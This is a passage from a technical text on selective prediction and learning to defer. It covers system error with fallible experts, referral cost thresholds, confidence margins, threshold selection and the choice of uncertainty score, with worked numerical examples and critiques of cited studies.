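A retention curve is computed as if every referred case were answered correctly and at no cost. Real experts make mistakes, and their time costs money. To decide how many cases to refer, a service therefore also needs to know the expert's error rate on those cases and the cost of each referral.

### The error of the whole system

A service gives a wrong answer when the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, or when the expert receives a case and gets it wrong. Generalised risk counts the model's errors per case received. Adding the expert's errors on the same scale gives

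system error = generalised risk + referral rate × expert's error rate on the referred cases

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the expected value of this quantity as the loss when they train a classifier together with a rule for whether the classifier or the expert answers.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of all cases and on 30% of its most uncertain fifth. Out of 100 cases, that fifth contains six of the ten errors, and the cases the model keeps contain the other four. Suppose also that an expert errs on 5% of all cases, but on 15% of the model's most uncertain fifth and 2.5% of the rest.

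| Cases referred | Expert's error on them | System error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| Most uncertain fifth | 0% (perfect expert) | 4% |
| Most uncertain fifth | 15% | 7% |
| Random fifth | 5% | 9% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Referring the most uncertain fifth of cases lowers the system error to 7%, whereas a manager who knew only the expert's average error rate would expect 4% + 1% = 5%.

The value of a referral is the model's chance of error minus the expert's. In the uncertain fifth, 100 referrals avoid 15 errors, half of what the retention curve implies. 100 random referrals avoid only 5. The expert makes a third as many errors on a random fifth as on the uncertain fifth, but the model seldom needs correcting there.

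### Cases that are hard for people too

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning when to defer, gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Measurements suggest that many cases that are hard for models are also hard for people. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. People's accuracy averaged about 95% across the ten classes but was only 90.9% on the images that a confidence rule referred to them, so their error rate on those images was nearly twice the average. When Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the referral rule together, people were right on 93.2% of the referred images, still below their average.

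*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) provides a second measurement, comparing a model with volunteers at deciding whether a wildlife camera image contains an animal. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. Someone who could always pick the better of the two answers would be right on 99.4%, so the volunteer and the model were both wrong on 0.6%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 0.1% of images. This implies that volunteers erred on about a fifth of the images that the model got wrong, roughly five times their average error rate. The correct labels came from agreement among volunteers, so some of these shared errors may be images on which the consensus was wrong.

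A person's average error rate can also hide which cases they tend to get wrong. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best human labeller on ImageNet had an error rate below 1.3% once the researchers removed the dog classes. Telling some breeds apart required advice from the American Kennel Club. A referral rule that sent this labeller mostly dogs would get much less accurate answers than the labeller's average error rate suggests.

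*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset, includes simulated experts whose errors depend on the features of the case. Some of these experts are less accurate than the model. The dataset is useful for testing referral methods, but not for measuring how often real analysts err on cases where a model is uncertain, because its experts are simulated.

People's error rates also depend on what the service shows them. Bondi and colleagues showed participants 80 images that the model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: with the model's prediction, with a notice that it had deferred, with both, or with neither. Participants did significantly better when they saw only the deferral notice. The researchers had balanced the images so that the model was right on only half of them, so its predictions could easily mislead. An evaluator who takes the expert's error rate from old labels may therefore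 get the wrong figure for a live service. The safest test set has answers from experts who saw the cases as the service will present them.

### When to stop referring

Chow's rule refers a case when its expected loss under the model exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. With a fallible expert, that cost has two parts: the expert's chance of error and the cost of the referral itself. If p is the model's chance of error on a case, e the expert's, and c the cost of a referral measured in errors, the rule becomes

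refer while p − e > c

The cost of a referral in errors, c, is the price of a referral divided by the price of a wrong answer. If a review costs 8 dollars and a wrong answer costs 200, then c = 0.04, and 25 reviews cost as much as one error. When c is zero, the rule compares only the model's and the expert's chances of being right, which Mozannar and Sontag prove is optimal for their loss.

The next table splits the earlier example's cases into fifths, with error rates that match the averages given there. The last two columns are running totals, in errors per 100 cases.

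| Fifth, most uncertain first | Model's error | Expert's error | Errors avoided per 100 referrals | System error so far | The same plus referral costs, c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 15% | 15 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 2nd | 12% | 4% | 8 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 3rd | 5% | 2% | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 2% | 2% | 0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 5th | 1% | 2% | −1 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

At this cost the service should refer two fifths of its cases. If it assumed a perfect expert, it would also refer the next fifth, because the model's 5% error rate there is above 4%.

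The decision to refer more cases should depend on the error rates for the next cases in line, not the average over all remaining cases. After the first fifth of cases is referred, the model's remaining answers and the expert's both have an average error rate of 5%, so a rule that stops when the averages match would stop there. But on the next cases in line, the model's error rate is 12% and the expert's is 4%, and referring them is worth the cost.

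The same rule can be read from the retention curve. Let G be the generalised risk at referral rate ρ. A small extra share of referrals, dρ, removes p·dρ model errors, adds e·dρ expert errors and costs c·dρ. The curve therefore falls with slope −p, and the total cost stops falling where

−dG/dρ = e + c

A service should refer cases as long as the curve falls more steeply than e + c. If the uncertainty score is good, the curve flattens steadily and there is one stopping point. The curve can flatten and then steepen again if the score is poor, as in the ten-case example, where two errors were far apart in the ranking. The service then has to compare the total cost at each possible stopping point, because the first flat stretch may not be the best place to stop.

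If e and c are the same for every case, the model's uncertainty ranks the cases correctly for referral, and the expert affects only the threshold. If the expert's error rate varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the expert in the table erred on 40% of the first fifth. Referring those cases would add 10 errors per 100 referrals, while referring the second fifth would still avoid 8. The best policy would leave the most uncertain cases to the model and refer the next ones, which a single threshold on the model's uncertainty cannot do.

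*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows this with a second model in place of a human expert. The first model recognised all the ImageNet classes. The second, a dog specialist, was trained on every dog image but, in the extreme setting, only 2% of the others. Referring images based on the first model's confidence alone sent the specialist many that it could not recognise. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence referred only dog images and was more accurate. For a human expert, such a rule needs a sample of past decisions to estimate e for each kind of case.

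### Setting the costs

The choice of c can determine whether the model makes any of the final decisions. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies models that first predict features a person can name and then use them to choose a class. A person can take over either step. In one experiment with a perfect expert and a deferral cost below 0.05, the system passed every final decision to the person, so its 100% accuracy was entirely the expert's. As the cost rose, the system went back to behaving like the model without referral.

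Assuming that referral carries no penalty leads to the same extreme. In a 2026 paper on scientific claims, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban assume that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining carries no penalty. The best policy is then to abstain whenever there is any chance of error. The paper, which shares the title *Knowing When Not to Answer* with the music study mentioned earlier, therefore ranks the two kinds of mistake but needs something else to set a useful threshold, such as a limit on the number of unanswered claims.

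When some errors are worse than others, p must be the expected loss, not just the chance of error. Suppose missing an abnormality on a cervical slide is as bad as ten false alarms. If the model calls a slide normal with a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 false alarms. If it calls another abnormal with a 15% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.15. The slide called normal should therefore go to the expert first, even though the model is more confident about it.

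The cost ratio can also change which model is better. In the Pap smear study, the ensemble missed four more abnormal images than the single network but raised ten fewer false alarms. By these counts, the single network is better at full coverage if a miss costs more than 2.5 times as much as a false alarm. Albzour and Lam suggest a version of the risk-coverage curve that uses clinical costs instead of error counts.

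### Budgets and targets

Many services cannot put a price on an error, but they know how many cases their experts can read or what error rate they can tolerate. If expert capacity is fixed, the natural measure is the error rate at the corresponding coverage. If the maximum error rate is fixed, it is the largest coverage that meets that limit.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gives an example of an operating point. On 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, raising the confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6% at 98.7% coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. These percentages correspond to 70 errors in 296 answers and 18 errors in 191. The 105 answers that the higher threshold withheld therefore included 52 errors, or about half. Any expert who errs on fewer than half of those questions would reduce the system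 error, although the paper does not test one. (The same error rate required a lower coverage when the model saw fewer video frames.)

*Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), a study of chest X-rays, reports the referral rate needed to reach a target F1 score. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. To reach an F1 of 0.96 for fluid around the lungs, an existing method referred 69% of patients, and a version that took uncertainty into account referred 36%. For a collapsed lung, with a target of 0.84, the rates were 75% and 51%. A hospital can convert such figures directly into working hours, since the first comparison means 33 fewer expert readings per 100 patients. But the F1 scores cover only the patients the model kept, so they don't measure the quality of the expert's readings.

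Results at a target can contradict results based on the area under the full curve. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains a small model to judge both answers about images and the image crops offered as evidence for them, and compares it with a similar model trained only to judge whether the answer is right. The results below are for Gemini-3-Pro's answers on HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about high-resolution images.

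| | AURC | Coverage at 1% error | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer only | 0.035 | 4.5% | about 56% |
| SIEVES | 0.044 | 14.4% | about 51% |

SIEVES has the worse AURC but three times the coverage at the strictest target, 1% error. Rodriguez and Rohrbach don't print the coverage at 5% error for this test, but it follows from the averages they report over seven targets from 1% to 30%. Gemini-3-Pro was wrong on only 9.9% of the questions, so both systems have full coverage at the five targets of 10% and above. The averages are therefore almost equal, at 80.1% and 80.8%, even though the better system depends on whether the user tolerates 1% or 5% error.

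A partial area suits a service whose budget varies within a known range, for example with the number of experts on duty. With a perfect expert, the earlier 95% accurate model with random referral has an average error of 4.5% over referral rates from 0 to 20%, and 3% over rates from 30 to 50%. The 70% accurate model with oracle referral averages 20% and 0% over the same ranges. A full area makes sense for a general benchmark whose future users have nothing in common. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the curves, because when two curves cross, there is usually a range that favours each one.

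### Accuracy of a model and its reviewers

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed budget-based measures for moderating online comments. A model sends a fraction α of the comments to a human moderator and decides the rest itself. Oracle-model collaborative accuracy (OC-Acc) is the accuracy of the combined decisions when the moderator is always right. It equals one minus the generalised risk, so a plot of OC-Acc against α is a retention curve turned upside down.

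They split it into the model's own accuracy and its "review efficiency", the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong:

OC-Acc = accuracy + α × review efficiency

For the model with 10% errors and a review budget of one fifth, this is 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.96. If the expert errs on 15% of the reviewed cases, subtracting that rate from the review efficiency gives 0.90 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.93, which matches the 7% system error found earlier. Review efficiency cannot exceed the model's error rate divided by α, which is 50% here. It therefore tends to fall as the budget grows, and comparisons are fair only at the same budget.

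Accuracy is a weak measure when one class is rare. Only about 2.5% of the news comments in the benchmark were toxic, so a program that approved everything would be about 97.5% accurate. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a collaborative version of the AUC, which measures how well toxic comments rank above harmless ones. They give each comment chosen for review its correct label at every toxicity threshold, then compute the area as usual. In effect, this moves reviewed toxic comments to the top of the ranking and reviewed harmless ones to the bottom.

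They tested five methods of estimating uncertainty with review budgets from 0.1% to 20%. On comments from Wikipedia discussions, sending the most uncertain comments for review worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores. The choice between these strategies affected the collaborative AUROC more than any change of model did. One method, which averages runs of a network with random units switched off, sometimes had the best review efficiency but never the best collaborative AUC, because its predictions were weaker.

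OC-Acc and collaborative AUC can also disagree. At large budgets, review by toxicity score became more efficient than review by uncertainty, yet its collaborative AUC stayed lower. Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that the gain in efficiency does not improve the whole system. By their formula, however, it must raise OC-Acc, since the model's accuracy and the budget are the same for both strategies. Whether the whole system improves depends on whether the platform's operators care about correct decisions at a fixed toxicity threshold or about the ranking over all thresholds.

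All these results assume a perfect moderator, and the paper leaves tests with real moderators to future work. The assumption is doubtful for comments whose toxicity is a matter of interpretation, on which moderators are likely to disagree with each other. (Some researchers respond by referring only the cases whose uncertainty an expert could resolve.)

### Few cases, wide margins

The error rate at a low-coverage operating point is estimated from few retained cases. Suppose a model makes no errors on the 100 cases it keeps. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. A true error rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. In general, zero errors in n cases gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the true error rate.

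An evaluator therefore needs about 300 retained cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%. If the model keeps only a fifth of its cases, the test set must have about 1,500. The margins are wider when there are a few errors. Ortiz reports 18 errors in 191 answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 14%. Ortiz has good evidence that the threshold helps, but only a rough figure for the remaining error.

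The simple limit also holds only if the evaluator fixed the threshold before looking at the results. Albzour and Lam's ensemble made no errors up to 72.8% coverage, or about 668 images, but they found this coverage by looking for the first error. Any classifier has an observed error rate of zero before its first error, so the formula's upper limit of 0.45% does not apply here. If they had instead tested ten thresholds fixed in advance and found no errors at this one, an upper limit valid for all ten would be about 0.8%. Albzour and Lam warn against treating this coverage as a validated threshold for clinical use.

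### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a threshold on the test set makes the reported error rate too low. Suppose the target is 1%, and a threshold with a true error rate of 2% keeps 300 test cases. There is a 15% chance that the test set will show three errors or fewer, so that the threshold appears to meet the target. An evaluator who tries many thresholds and picks the one with the largest coverage is more likely to find one that passes by luck.

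The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and measure the error on another. This gives an honest estimate, but the chosen threshold may still miss the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, add a safety margin with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a target error rate, a small permitted probability of failure δ, and m labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. The procedure is as follows:

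1. Sort the cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the retained cases and the errors among them, and compute an upper limit on the true error rate from the binomial distribution.
3. If the limit is below the target, try a lower confidence threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat about log₂ m times, halving the range of thresholds each time.

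Each limit uses a failure probability of δ divided by the number of steps. The chance that any limit fails is then less than δ, so the guarantee still holds after the search.

Geifman and El-Yaniv report results for a network on CIFAR-10 with a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001. The network reached 78.2% coverage with a 0.79% error rate on the set used for the search, and 78.6% coverage with a 0.92% error rate on a separate test set. The test error stayed below the target in all six of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

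The printed guarantees are nevertheless stronger than the stated data can support. The search set had about 5,000 images, so the first result corresponds to about 31 errors in 3,911 retained images. With δ divided over 13 steps, the binomial formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, but Geifman and El-Yaniv print 0.99%. A limit of 0.99% would hold with about 88% confidence, not 99.9%. The method is sound, but a user who applied it as described would get lower coverage than the table reports.

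*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. The paper uses it because a threshold that just meets the error target on a held-out set can miss it on new data, and suggests that an expert could examine the rejected identifications. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only the answers that the model keeps. With a target of 1%, a coverage of 80% and an expert who errs on 15% of the referred cases, the system error could be as high as 3.8%, including 3 percentage points from the expert.

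Even when a threshold is chosen to fit a budget, the number of referrals varies from day to day. If the threshold refers 20% of cases on average and 1,000 independent cases arrive each day, there will usually be between 175 and 225 referrals. A team with time for exactly 200 would have too many on almost half of the days. The service needs spare capacity, a queue, or a rule for which cases to return to the model.

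### Comparing two systems

Two systems tested on the same cases tend to do poorly on the same ones, so a comparison should pair their results by case. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator draws bootstrap samples of the test cases, keeping both systems' predictions and scores, and any expert answer, attached to each case. For each sample, the evaluator applies the same budget or target to both systems and records the difference in the chosen measure. After a few thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

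Pairing the results case by case can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose that, at the same referral rate, system A gives 60 wrong answers in 1,000 cases and system B gives 75. Both are wrong on 50 of these cases. The difference is 1.5 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval from −0.7 to 3.7 points, so either system could be better. The paired interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points, because it depends only on the 35 cases where only one system was right.

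If a system made no errors at the chosen threshold, every bootstrap resample will also have none and the interval will run from zero to zero, so the evaluator should use the binomial limit instead. If the evaluator chose the threshold from the data, each resample should repeat that choice, or the interval will be too narrow. If a patient contributed several scans, the evaluator should resample patients instead of scans, since errors on the same patient are likely to occur together.

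### Pooling folds

Researchers with small data sets often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train a model on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been used for testing. Combining the test predictions from all folds to draw a single curve changes the curve, because confidence scores from different models may not be on the same scale.

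Suppose each of two folds has five test cases and one error, and each model gives the error its lowest confidence. Both rankings are perfect, with an AURC of 0.04 and a failure AUROC of 1. If every score from the first model is higher than every score from the second, the combined list has errors at ranks 5 and 10. Its AURC rises to 0.095 and its failure AUROC falls to 0.75.

The Pap smear study shows the effect on real data. The AURCs given earlier were averages over five folds. Combining the predictions from all folds raises the single network's AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0072 and lowers the ensemble's from 0.0022 to 0.0020, so the ensemble's advantage grows from a factor of about two to more than three and a half. Albzour and Lam attribute the discrepancy to rescaling confidence separately in each fold. Their significance test, based on the fold averages, gave p = 0.028, which they advise treating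 with caution because the five training sets overlap.

The two systems' coverages before the first error also come from the combined list. A hospital would use one trained system with one scale of confidence, and neither figure describes how such a system would rank images. The coverage before the first error in each fold would be a better guide, though it would vary widely because each fold has so few images.

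## Which uncertainty score to refer on

When the expert can also make mistakes, the best referral rule compares the model's chance of error on a case with the expert's. An uncertainty score stands in for the model's chance of error. One model can supply several such scores, and they can rank the same cases differently.

### The chance of error gives the best order

When predictions count only as right or wrong, the best score to refer on would be each prediction's true chance of error, if it were known. If the machine keeps k cases, the expected number of errors among them is the sum of their chances of error. For every k, this sum is smallest when the machine keeps the k cases with the lowest chances. No other score can therefore have a better expected curve at any coverage, or a better expected AURC or AUGRC.

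If a model's probabilities are correct and it chooses the most probable class, its chance of error is one minus that class's probability. With two classes, entropy ranks cases in the same order, because it falls steadily as the higher probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

With three classes, the two scores can rank cases differently. If the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the chance of error is 50% and the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). If they are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the chance of error falls to 40%, but the entropy rises to 0.95 nats. Entropy increases when the remaining probability is spread over more classes, but this spread doesn't affect the chance that the chosen class is right.

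The disagreement can be much larger with many classes. Suppose one of 100 classes has a probability of 0.9 and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy is 0.78, so referral by entropy would send this case to the expert before a case split evenly between two classes, even though the chance of error is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

### Why mutual information can misorder errors

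An ensemble offers three entropy-based scores: total uncertainty, its aleatoric part and its epistemic part. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, which measures how much we would expect to learn about the right parameters by seeing the true class. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. The table shows four two-member ensembles on a two-class problem, with uncertainties in nats. The chance of error assumes that the members' average probabilities are the true ones.

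| Members' probabilities for the first class | Chance of error | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 20.5% | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Total uncertainty ranks the four cases in order of their chance of error. Mutual information ranks the third case above the first, although the first is more than twice as likely to be wrong. The aleatoric part wrongly ranks the fourth case above the second. These misrankings occur because each part leaves out something that contributes to errors.

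Traub and colleagues report AUGRC results consistent with this reasoning. They treated repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) as an ensemble. The table gives AUGRC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) on test data that resemble the training data.

| Data set | Highest probability | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 53.1 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
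| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 42.8 | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| BREEDS (photographs) | 6.89 | 6.98 | 7.28 |
| CAMELYON (lymph node tissue, two classes) | 5.64 | 5.64 | 6.13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.55 |

The highest probability is best or tied for best in every row, and mutual information is worst. The exact tie on CAMELYON is expected in theory because the task has two classes. All three scores come from the same runs of the same network, so their results differ only because they rank the cases differently.

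Most of the gaps are small. The largest is on CIFAR-100, where mutual information is 6.3 points behind the highest probability. If the network is right about 73% of the time, as a similar one was in Jaeger and colleagues' tests, that gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 in failure AUROC. On iWildCam the three scores are within about 2% of each other, and a different training run could change the results more than a different score would.

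Traub and colleagues also rank a score called MCD-EE, which appears to be the average entropy of the single runs and therefore the aleatoric part. By AUGRC, it ranked one or two places below total entropy on all six of their data sets. Its rank on CIFAR-100 implies an AUGRC between 56.6 and 57.5, which is better than that of mutual information but no better than that of total entropy.

### The case for epistemic scores

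Referring cases by their chance of error assumes that the expert can correct the model's errors. When two diseases look identical on a scan, the model is wrong half the time, and so is a doctor who sees only the scan. Referring the case takes the doctor's time and prevents no errors on average. Referral is more useful for a scan from an unfamiliar machine, which the model may get wrong because it was trained on too few like it, but which a doctor can read easily.

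Let p be the model's chance of error on a case, and let b be the lowest chance of error that anyone could achieve from the same input. An ideal expert with no other information errs with probability b, so a referral prevents p − b errors on average. The noise is part of both p and b, so it cancels out. If the model has already chosen the most probable class, p equals b and the referral gains nothing, however uncertain the case is. Such a referral can prevent only errors due to the model's limited knowledge, which epistemic uncertainty is meant to identify.

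Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases and its expert can read 100. The model is wrong on 50% of 100 noisy cases, 20% of 100 unfamiliar cases and 1% of the other 800. The expert is wrong on 50% of the noisy cases and 2% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Cases referred | Model's errors among the cases it keeps | Selective risk | Expert's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 7.8% | 0 | 78 |
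| The noisy 100, by chance of error | 28 | 3.1% | 50 | 78 |
| The unfamiliar 100, by epistemic uncertainty | 58 | 6.4% | 2 | 60 |

Referring the noisy cases wastes the expert's time, while referring the unfamiliar ones prevents 18 errors. Yet the wasteful policy looks much better on the standard curves, because they drop the referred cases or count them as solved. This follows from the result at the start of the section that no score can beat the chance of error on these curves in expectation. A score that correctly singles out avoidable errors can at best match it. The dropout results above therefore cannot settle whether a service should refer on mutual information.

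How far the argument applies depends on what the expert knows. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise given the model's input, but an expert often has more information. If a doctor can order a blood test that separates the two diseases, the noisy scans may be the most valuable ones to refer. Even when shown the same image, people are often right where a model is unsure. In Mozannar and Sontag's test, they were right on about nine in ten of the referred photographs, so very little of the model's uncertainty on those photographs can have been noise to a person.

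A harder problem is that mutual information does not measure p − b. In the ensemble whose members give the first class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, both members choose that class. Whichever member is right, that class is the best answer, and an ideal expert who saw only the same input would also choose it. The avoidable error is therefore zero, but the mutual information is 0.14 because the members disagree about how often that answer will be wrong.

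Replacing entropy with the chance of error in the usual decomposition gives a score that does match the argument:

expected avoidable error = average of the members' highest probabilities − highest probability in the average prediction

The score is zero for the 0.99 and 0.60 ensemble. For the members that give 0.90 and 0.10, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because one of them must be wrong about the class. But if every member makes the same error, as can happen when they all fit straight lines to a curved boundary, the score will be zero even though the prediction is wrong.

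To test an epistemic score, an evaluator needs the expert's answers on the test cases. The evaluator can then plot the whole system's error against the referral rate for each candidate score. A score that finds avoidable errors will produce lower error at the same referral rate.

### What counts as epistemic

The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the model represents its knowledge. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, studied models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations or products bought together. These models predict each item's class partly from its neighbours, and the paper examines what they should do when two neighbours conflict.

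Suppose one neighbour's evidence amounts to 100 observations of the first class and 10 of the second, and the other's to 10 and 100. An existing method, the graph posterior network, averages the counts to 55 of each, which is strong evidence that the true probability is near one half. Damke and Hüllermeier's method keeps the two sets of counts separate and weights them equally, so the true probability is probably near 0.91 or near 0.09. Total uncertainty is 0.69 nats with either method, but epistemic uncertainty is 0.005 nats for the averaged counts and 0.39 nats for the separate ones.

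Damke and Hüllermeier argue that the conflict should count as epistemic when more neighbours will arrive and resolve it, as new citations do, and as aleatoric when the neighbours are fixed, as they are for an atom in a molecule. This is sensible, but it shows that two models with the same predictions and the same total uncertainty can disagree almost completely about the epistemic part. The highest probability avoids this problem because it depends only on the average prediction.

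The same choice affects how closely the scores agree. When each score was used to detect items from classes absent in training, the graph posterior network's total and aleatoric scores had AUROCs within 0.02 percentage points of each other on all six network datasets, so they must have ordered the items in nearly the same way. On one citation network, the method that keeps opinions separate had AUROCs of 85.7% for total uncertainty, 88.5% for aleatoric uncertainty and 45.2% for mutual information.

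Damke and Hüllermeier also drew accuracy-rejection curves for each score. Accuracy generally rose with the rejection rate, but with mutual information the accuracy of their own method fell at high rejection rates on three of the six networks. They suspect that a known oddity of mutual information caused the drop. When there is no evidence, so that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be the true one, mutual information is 0.19 nats, about half the 0.39 nats for the two conflicting neighbours, who have 220 observations between them. Referral by mutual information can therefore keep cases for which the model has no evidence. Two other epistemic scores, one based on the amount of evidence and the other on how widely the possible probabilities spread, did not produce the drop.

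### Credal scores

Another way to represent limited knowledge is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. The predictions of an ensemble's members, together with all mixtures of them, form a credal set. Older measures of uncertainty for such sets are hard to compute or interpret. For example, the generalised Hartley measure sums over every subset of the classes, and 100 classes have about 10^30 subsets.

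González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, propose measures based on distance. They treat a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 as fully certain, and measure how far the credal set is from the nearest such prediction. For the distance they use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of classes. The measures then take a simple form:

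- Total uncertainty is one minus the largest guaranteed probability of any class, where a class's guaranteed probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is a range. For each distribution in the set, it is one minus the highest probability.
- Epistemic uncertainty is half of the largest distance between two distributions in the set.

For a single distribution, the first two measures both equal the chance of error, so a credal score ranks cases in the best order when all ensemble members agree. When members disagree, total uncertainty is the worst-case chance of error. If two members give an answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, total uncertainty is 0.40. If they give it 0.90 and 0.10, total uncertainty is 0.90, because either answer could have a 90% chance of being wrong.

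Scoring by the worst case gives one unusual member a lot of influence. Suppose nine of ten members give the first class 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.30. The credal total is 0.70, although the average prediction has only a 7.9% chance of error. If all ten members instead give the first class 0.60, the credal total is 0.40 and the chance of error is 40%. A service using the credal total would refer the first case before the second. This is defensible if the ensemble's average cannot be trusted, for example because most members share a flaw. If the average is about right, the service will refer many correct predictions before predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

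González-García and colleagues report that their measures perform competitively with existing ones on standard benchmarks and require little computation. This supports using them where an application requires a credal set anyway, but it is not enough reason to replace the highest probability of an ordinary ensemble as the referral score.

### Entropy in language models

Semantic entropy is computed over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning, because a language model that answers in free text has no short list of classes. If the model gives the same answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong.

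Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal state after the question to predict whether the answer will be right. They trained the probe on questions with known correct answers. The results below are for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The last column is the rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 would mean they order the questions identically.

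| Model | Failure AUROC, probe | Failure AUROC, semantic entropy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |

Neither semantic entropy nor the probe's score is better for every model, and the two scores agree only moderately. For Qwen, many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, while the probe's scores for them varied.

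Such a group of ties limits how far referral can lower the error rate. Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and 420 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones have zero entropy. The strictest threshold keeps all 480, of which 12.5% are wrong. If every other error ranks above every correct answer, a looser threshold can keep all 700 correct answers and only the 60 tied errors, which lowers the error rate to 7.9%. No threshold on semantic entropy can do better, although the failure AUROC is 0.86, slightly higher than Qwen's. A service can therefore have a good failure AUROC and still never reach a 5% error rate.

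Phillips and colleagues trained a logistic regression to combine the entropy score with the probe's output, turning a weighted sum of the two into a probability. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved failure AUROC and E-AURC in most of their tests. The main exception was semantic entropy on a set of hard medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target.

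The probe's advantage fits the theory, because the probe estimates the chance of error directly, while entropy is a proxy for it. However, the probe needs labelled answers and may be wrong on topics its training questions did not cover. The four models also have only three to eight billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently.

### Matching the score to the loss

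The highest probability gives the best order only when all errors count equally. If the expert is always right, the best score for any loss is the prediction's expected loss. For a right-or-wrong loss, this is the chance of error, but for other losses it can order the cases quite differently.

Suppose a model that grades disease severity is split evenly between grades 1 and 2 for one patient, and between grades 1 and 5 for another. Both cases have the same highest probability and the same entropy. If the loss is the number of grades by which the prediction misses, the expected loss is 0.5 for the first patient and 2 for the second, so the second should go to the doctor first. Haas and Hüllermeier object to entropy because it does not change when the same probabilities move to different grades.

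Variance does account for the distance between grades, and is 0.25 for the first patient and 4 for the second. But it treats the grades as equally spaced numbers, which Haas and Hüllermeier consider questionable. The step from "mild" to "moderate" may matter far less than the step from "severe" to "critical". If a service can state how harmful each kind of error is, it can compute the expected harm from the model's probabilities and use that to decide which patients to refer.

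Haas and Hüllermeier warn against training the model with the same loss. Suppose three grades are equally likely. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is lowest when the model gives each grade a probability of one third. A loss based on the expected number of grades missed is lowest when the model gives the middle grade a probability of 1. The middle grade is then a reasonable prediction, but the model appears completely certain of an answer that is wrong two times in three. In their experiments, cross-entropy led to better uncertainty estimates than losses designed for grades. It is usually better to train for accurate probabilities and account for the loss in the referral score.

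In regression, where the model predicts a number, the corresponding score for squared error is the total variance. For an ensemble this is the average of the variances that the members predict plus the variance of their mean predictions:

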